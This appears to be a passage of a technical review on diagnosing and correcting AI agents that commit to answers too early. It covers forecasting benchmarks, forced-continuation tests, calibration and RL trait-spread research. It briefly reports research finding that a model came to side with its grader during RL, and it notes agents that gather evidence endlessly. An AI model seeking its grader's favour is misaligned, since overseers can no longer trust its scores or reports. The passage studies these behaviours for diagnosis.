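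Another experiment shows more directly that early forecasts can make a model's later forecasts worse. The researchers gave every model the same weak set of first forecasts, which came from Qwen3.6 Plus. By the end, none of the models had raised its average score to zero, the score for never forecasting, although some had scored above zero when they started from their own forecasts. The models had the same news as before and saw their poor scores when questions resolved. An ideal forecaster could forecast early and still make full use of later evidence, but these models gave too little weight to evidence that contradicted the forecasts already on file.

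Some models benefited more from a change in procedure than from the score. Goel and colleagues built a setup that kept notes on each question, reminded the model which questions would resolve the next day, and made it update its notes before moving on. Qwen3.6 Plus and GLM 5.1 improved over the three months with this setup, but not with their usual software. The setup changed several things at once, so the results don't show which feature mattered.

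Comparisons between models and people depend on how the score treats timing and participation. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 humans in the spring 2026 Metaculus cup. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions. The second ranking is the better guide to its skill, because a bot can keep forecasting questions that people skip, and it gains a lot when skipped questions count as zero.

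Professional forecasters have beaten the best bots in every comparison Metaculus has run. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the latest one, in which professionals answered a third of the bots' questions and the organizers hid their forecasts from the 111 bots. These comparisons use a "spot" score, which counts only the forecast in place at one moment. This makes the comparison fair when people and bots start at different times, but it doesn't measure which group revises its forecasts better.

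## Testing whether an agent acts too early, and correcting it

An agent that answers quickly may have stopped too early, or it may already have had enough evidence. To tell which, a designer can compare when the agent stopped with the best stopping point given the actual harm from delay. If the two differ, further experiments can show why.

### Measuring what early answers lose

The test starts with tasks whose best stopping point the designer can calculate, such as puzzles with known odds or a simulation of the real job. The calculation should use the true losses from delay and error rather than the training reward.

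In the comma example, suppose each test really does reduce the value of a correct answer by 5%. The best rule is then the same as at γ = 0.9, which is to answer "commas" when commas are one result ahead and "semicolons" when semicolons are two ahead. Its expected reward is 0.890.

The designer next records what evidence the agent had when it committed and how sure it was. Asking about confidence during a run can change what the agent does next. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the question in a scratch copy of the conversation that the agent never sees again. There, the agent estimates its chance of success if it answers now and if it continues, which shows whether it expects more evidence to help.

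The third step is to force some runs to continue. The designer picks runs at random and copies each one just before the agent commits to an answer. In the copy, the designer blocks the answer and supplies more evidence. A script should choose that evidence, because an agent that searches badly could miss useful evidence and make continuing look pointless. A second copy should answer again with no new evidence, since being asked to reconsider can change an answer by itself.

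The last step is to calculate how much less reward the agent earns than it would under the best rule. The table covers an imaginary agent that tests 400 of 1,000 files, once each. The run counts and stated confidences are invented, and the other figures are calculated from the odds in the example.

| Evidence at commitment | Runs (invented) | Stated confidence (invented) | True chance of being right | Answers changed by two forced tests | Chance of being right after them | Reward lost per run |
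|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 92% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 93.6% | 0.190 |
| One result for commas | 264 | 96% | 95.5% | 4.6% | 98.2% | 0 |
| One result for semicolons | 136 | 93% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 95.3% | 0.103 |

The agent's average reward is 0.762 per file, 0.128 less than the best rule's, and almost 90% of that loss comes from files it never tested. In the second row, two more tests would change 4.6% of the answers, usually for the better. But the delay would lower the expected reward from 0.955 to 0.886, so the agent was right to stop. A changed answer therefore does not by itself show that the agent committed too early.

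The estimates also need a reasonable number of forced runs. With 100, a measured change rate of 25% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

On real tasks, the agent may know the answer before it searches. *FORT-Searcher* (2026) automatically flags runs in which the agent proposes the right answer before retrieving any support for it. Annotators who couldn't see the flags checked 200 runs and confirmed this behaviour in 89% of the flagged runs and 3% of the others. Such an early answer may come from memory or a lucky guess, and asking the same question several times with search switched off helps to tell which.

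### Finding the cause

In the invented example, the agent is 92% confident but has a 70% chance of being right, which suggests that it misjudges its uncertainty. But it could also stop early because the schedule rewards speed too heavily or because training left it with a poor policy. Three checks help to separate these causes, and the table shows the results to expect if only one cause is present.

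| Check | Schedule pays too much for speed | Agent misjudges its uncertainty | Training found a poor policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| State a smaller delay cost | gathers more where evidence is weak | little change until delay is almost free | little change, or a change unrelated to the evidence |
| Supply calibrated probabilities | little change | gathers more where evidence is weak | little change |
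| Retrain under a flat schedule | gathers much more | still stops where it is wrongly sure, at least at first | the same habit returns |

Suppose the designer changes the γ stated in the agent's prompt from 0.75 to 0.95. An agent that was correctly following the schedule should go from guessing at once to running 1.47 tests per file. An agent that wrongly puts the probability of commas at 95% should still guess at once, because even a certain answer one step later would be worth only 0.95. The designer should therefore also try a γ even closer to 1, so that waiting barely reduces the reward.

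If the agent ignores the delay penalty stated in its prompt, the reward schedule used in training may still be why it acts too early. An agent trained under a single schedule never had a reason to read the penalty from its prompt, so it may have learned to act early whatever the prompt says.

A change in timing isn't enough either, because the agent may be responding to something other than the evidence. Zhang and colleagues told models that each search would reduce their reward by 0.05, compared with 1 for a correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 then answered almost every question, whatever it had found. Three smaller models, which also knew their search budget, waited until the last permitted action to answer. When the researchers doubled the budget in a version without the search penalty, these models answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth but succeeded no more often.

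The designer can find out what the agent responds to by comparing runs at the same step. After two tests in the comma example, the probability of commas is 99.5% if both results favour commas and 70% if they conflict. An agent that stops equally often in both cases is probably responding to the number of tests rather than their results.

For the second check, the designer gives the agent the correct probabilities and the true delay penalty. Both are needed because at γ = 0.75, an agent that learns its true odds are 70% should still guess, so correcting the odds alone would seem to have no effect. If the agent has both and still guesses, misjudged uncertainty can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3-8B failed in this way on the box puzzles when it had the probabilities but couldn't reason before acting.

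In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu and colleagues propose locating such a failure more exactly by testing an agent on two versions of a task, one that gives it the evidence step it needs and one that only makes that step available. An agent that uses a test result well but never runs the test unprompted has trouble choosing to gather evidence. If it runs the test but ignores the result, gathering more evidence won't help.

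Retraining takes more compute than the other checks, but it tests the schedule directly. The designer trains two copies of the same starting model on the same tasks, with the same length limit and random seeds. One copy gets the original schedule, and the other gets the same reward for a correct answer at any step. If the second copy gathers much more evidence, the original schedule caused at least part of the tendency to act early. The second copy is only for diagnosis, because its reward doesn't favor finishing sooner and it may gather too much.

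The comparison needs several seeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a search agent under three rewards, with three seeds each. Two rewards gave partial credit for overlap with the correct answer, and the third required an exact match. Tool calls fell under both partial-credit rewards but stayed high under the exact-match reward. Scoring answers differently can therefore change how much an agent searches, even without a bonus for speed. In one seed, accuracy under a partial-credit reward collapsed between steps 130 and 190 of training, so a designer who saw only that run could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

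A designer who can't retrain an agent can instead split its work between the trained model and the version from before RL. *CO-GRAFT* (Selvendran, 2026) divides a search agent's work into four roles, which are reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing queries, and extracting the final answer. Either model can take each role, giving 16 combinations. If runs become shorter whenever the trained model decides whether to search or answer, RL has changed that decision. Selvendran used the method to explain gains in accuracy and found that better queries never accounted for more than 15% of them. Applied to haste, the method could show which part of the agent had changed, but not which part of the reward caused the change.

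### Early commitment in current models

Search agents often answer with little evidence. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) examined 28,493 recorded runs step by step. *DoGBench* (2026) reports that this study found agents trained with RL answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. That figure probably overstates how often they acted too early, since some of the answers may have come from memory and some of the missing evidence may not have been worth the delay.

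Tasks with exact probabilities remove part of this doubt. In the hidden-fact games used by Sin and colleagues, 34.5 to 43.1% of answers still came before the best answer reached a probability of 0.95, after training that scored each step against the exact probabilities. With another training method, the range was 43.0 to 52.9%.

Agents may also stop because many pages repeat the same false claim. In *EchoSpec* (2026), 53 to 72% of runs reached the primary source when one page repeated the claim, but only 20 to 31% did when eight pages repeated it. The agents weighed the evidence well once they had it. Training on ordinary questions had never rewarded them for searching past repeated claims, which points to the third cause.

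In a June 2026 study, Mehta and Datta looked for signs of early commitment in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions and compared the activations at the fourth step. When the activations were more alike, the runs varied less in length (correlation −0.35). Much of this was because the runs had retrieved similar text. Similarity in the retrieved text predicted the variation better (−0.63), and once the researchers accounted for that similarity, the activations added no clear information. On the harder half of the questions, the activations did not predict the variation in length.

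Mehta and Datta also told the model to commit to a strategy partway through its runs. The runs varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but accuracy did not improve. They never gave the model contrary evidence after it had settled to see whether it would change course, so the results can't show that it settled too early. Forcing runs to continue would test this.

In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (July 2026) had a model hand an arithmetic question to one of two other models in each of 50 rounds. One of these peers was right 60% of the time and the other 50%, and the model saw their records before each choice. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 usually settled on one peer within a few rounds and kept choosing it, and in many runs that was the worse peer. A standard algorithm, which adds a bonus to options it has tried less often, chose the better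 peer more consistently.

Choosing the worse peer doesn't prove haste, because the two peers are hard to tell apart. Even after 25 questions to each, the worse peer would have the better record about 20% of the time. Choosing quickly is stronger evidence of haste, because the records contain very little information after a few rounds and trying the better peer again would have lost nothing. In larger experiments, models prompted to balance exploring with using what they knew often did worse than if they had picked peers at random.

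Neither study varied a reward schedule, so neither can show that a schedule caused the models to commit early. Both used existing models, whose earlier training may have included rewards for brevity or speed. The studies do show that models can commit early even when a task offers no bonus for it. The newest model in either study was GPT-5, from 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### Whether haste spreads to other tasks

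A designer might train an agent to answer quickly in customer chats and then use it to repair code. There is little direct evidence on whether the haste would carry over to the code repair, so the best guide is research on how other traits spread in training.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, adapt the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread by selection. For each possible response, let ω be its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Let s be 1 if the response is hasty and 0 if it isn't. Then

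change in the share of hasty responses = covariance of ω and s.

Suppose half of the responses are hasty and training makes them 10% more likely on average. The covariance is 0.05, so the share of hasty responses rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the reward doesn't depend on speed, for example because hasty responses more often fit within the length limit.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small model that answered arithmetic questions with hints from a user. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, but training also changed how susceptible the model was to wrong hints, and the equation closely tracked that change. But calculating ω requires the model's probabilities after the training step, so on other tasks the equation can measure a change in haste once it has begun but can't predict it from the reward alone.

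*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis.

If this also applies to haste, adding more environments could help or hurt. If they all reward speed, answering quickly works in every environment and should generalize. If some penalize early answers, a better general strategy is to weigh the penalty for delay in each case. Varying the penalty for delay should therefore matter more than varying the subject matter, although nobody seems to have tested this.

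Results for other traits suggest caution. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that a model sided more with its grader as RL went on. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce this with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover. (imperfectly but significantly better than chance)* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes a contest to predict how training a model on one of 24 tendencies would affect the others. The best outside entry scored 0.36 out of a possible 0.85, or 0.28 if its blank predictions counted as zero. That project trained models on examples instead of using RL, but it shows that such effects are hard to predict.

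A designer can directly measure how much a habit of acting early carries over to new environments by training one copy of the agent with the early bonus and another without it, then testing both in an environment that neither has seen. If the first copy stops earlier on the same evidence, the habit has carried over. The new environment should have a much smaller penalty for delay than the training one, because otherwise stopping early might be correct.

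### Matching the correction to the cause

Each correction can introduce a new fault, including making the agent act too late. The designer should therefore repeat the test after each correction, forcing some runs to answer early and others to continue.

| Finding | Correction | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| The schedule pays too much for speed | Reduce the premium to match the true delay cost | Longer runs, which may hit a length limit |
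| The agent misjudges its uncertainty | Calibrate its confidence on separate tasks | Wrong estimates can do more harm than none |
| Training found a poor policy | Add examples of useful gathering, or score each step | The agent may gather out of habit |
| The agent gathers without end | Charge for each step, or enforce a stopping rule | The agent may leave before a source recovers |

In the comma example, correcting γ from 0.75 to 0.95 would raise the true expected reward from 0.70 to 0.890 if the agent then followed the best rule. Removing the discount entirely would go too far, because the agent would have no reason to stop before it reached a limit.

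To correct misjudged uncertainty, *SeekerGym* (2026) asks a model how complete its search is and then applies conformal calibration. This method uses past errors to turn the estimate into a range that contains the true figure a chosen share of the time. The model's own estimates were imperfect, but the ranges were usable for deciding when to stop searching. The chosen share is guaranteed only if new tasks resemble those used for calibration, so a designer should recalibrate when the tasks change.

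An agent's beliefs should be calibrated before any attempt to make it act on them. Sin and colleagues tried adding a reward term tied to the beliefs the agent writes down, then looked at turns where it had written that only one answer was possible. When the evidence supported that belief, the agent committed to an answer on 98% of turns with the term and 66% without it. When the evidence still allowed several answers, it committed on 95% with the term and 32% without it. The term made the agent act more consistently on its beliefs, including the mistaken ones, which therefore did more harm.

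Changing the reward may do nothing if the agent almost never gathers evidence, because RL then has little to reinforce, as in the key-and-hammer puzzles. Examples of useful gathering can help, but they should include cases where the agent rightly answers at once, or it may learn to gather evidence every time. Another option is to take the choice away from the model. Choi and colleagues improved results by having an algorithm select peers, with a bonus for those it had less information about.

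Agents that never stop gathering evidence need the opposite test. Zhang and colleagues gave seven agents a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. The agents whose judgements they recorded called a failing tool's results useless 97 to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. When the researchers forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer at that point, it got 114 of 284 questions right, though it had answered only one of them when it wasn't forced.

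Writing a stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly. The researchers then had the software enforce it, so that after five consecutive useless results the agent could only answer. Claude Haiku 4.5's average success rate across six patterns of tool failure rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The limit of five is a compromise, because some tools recovered after up to three failures, and stopping at the first useless result would have lost the evidence they later returned.
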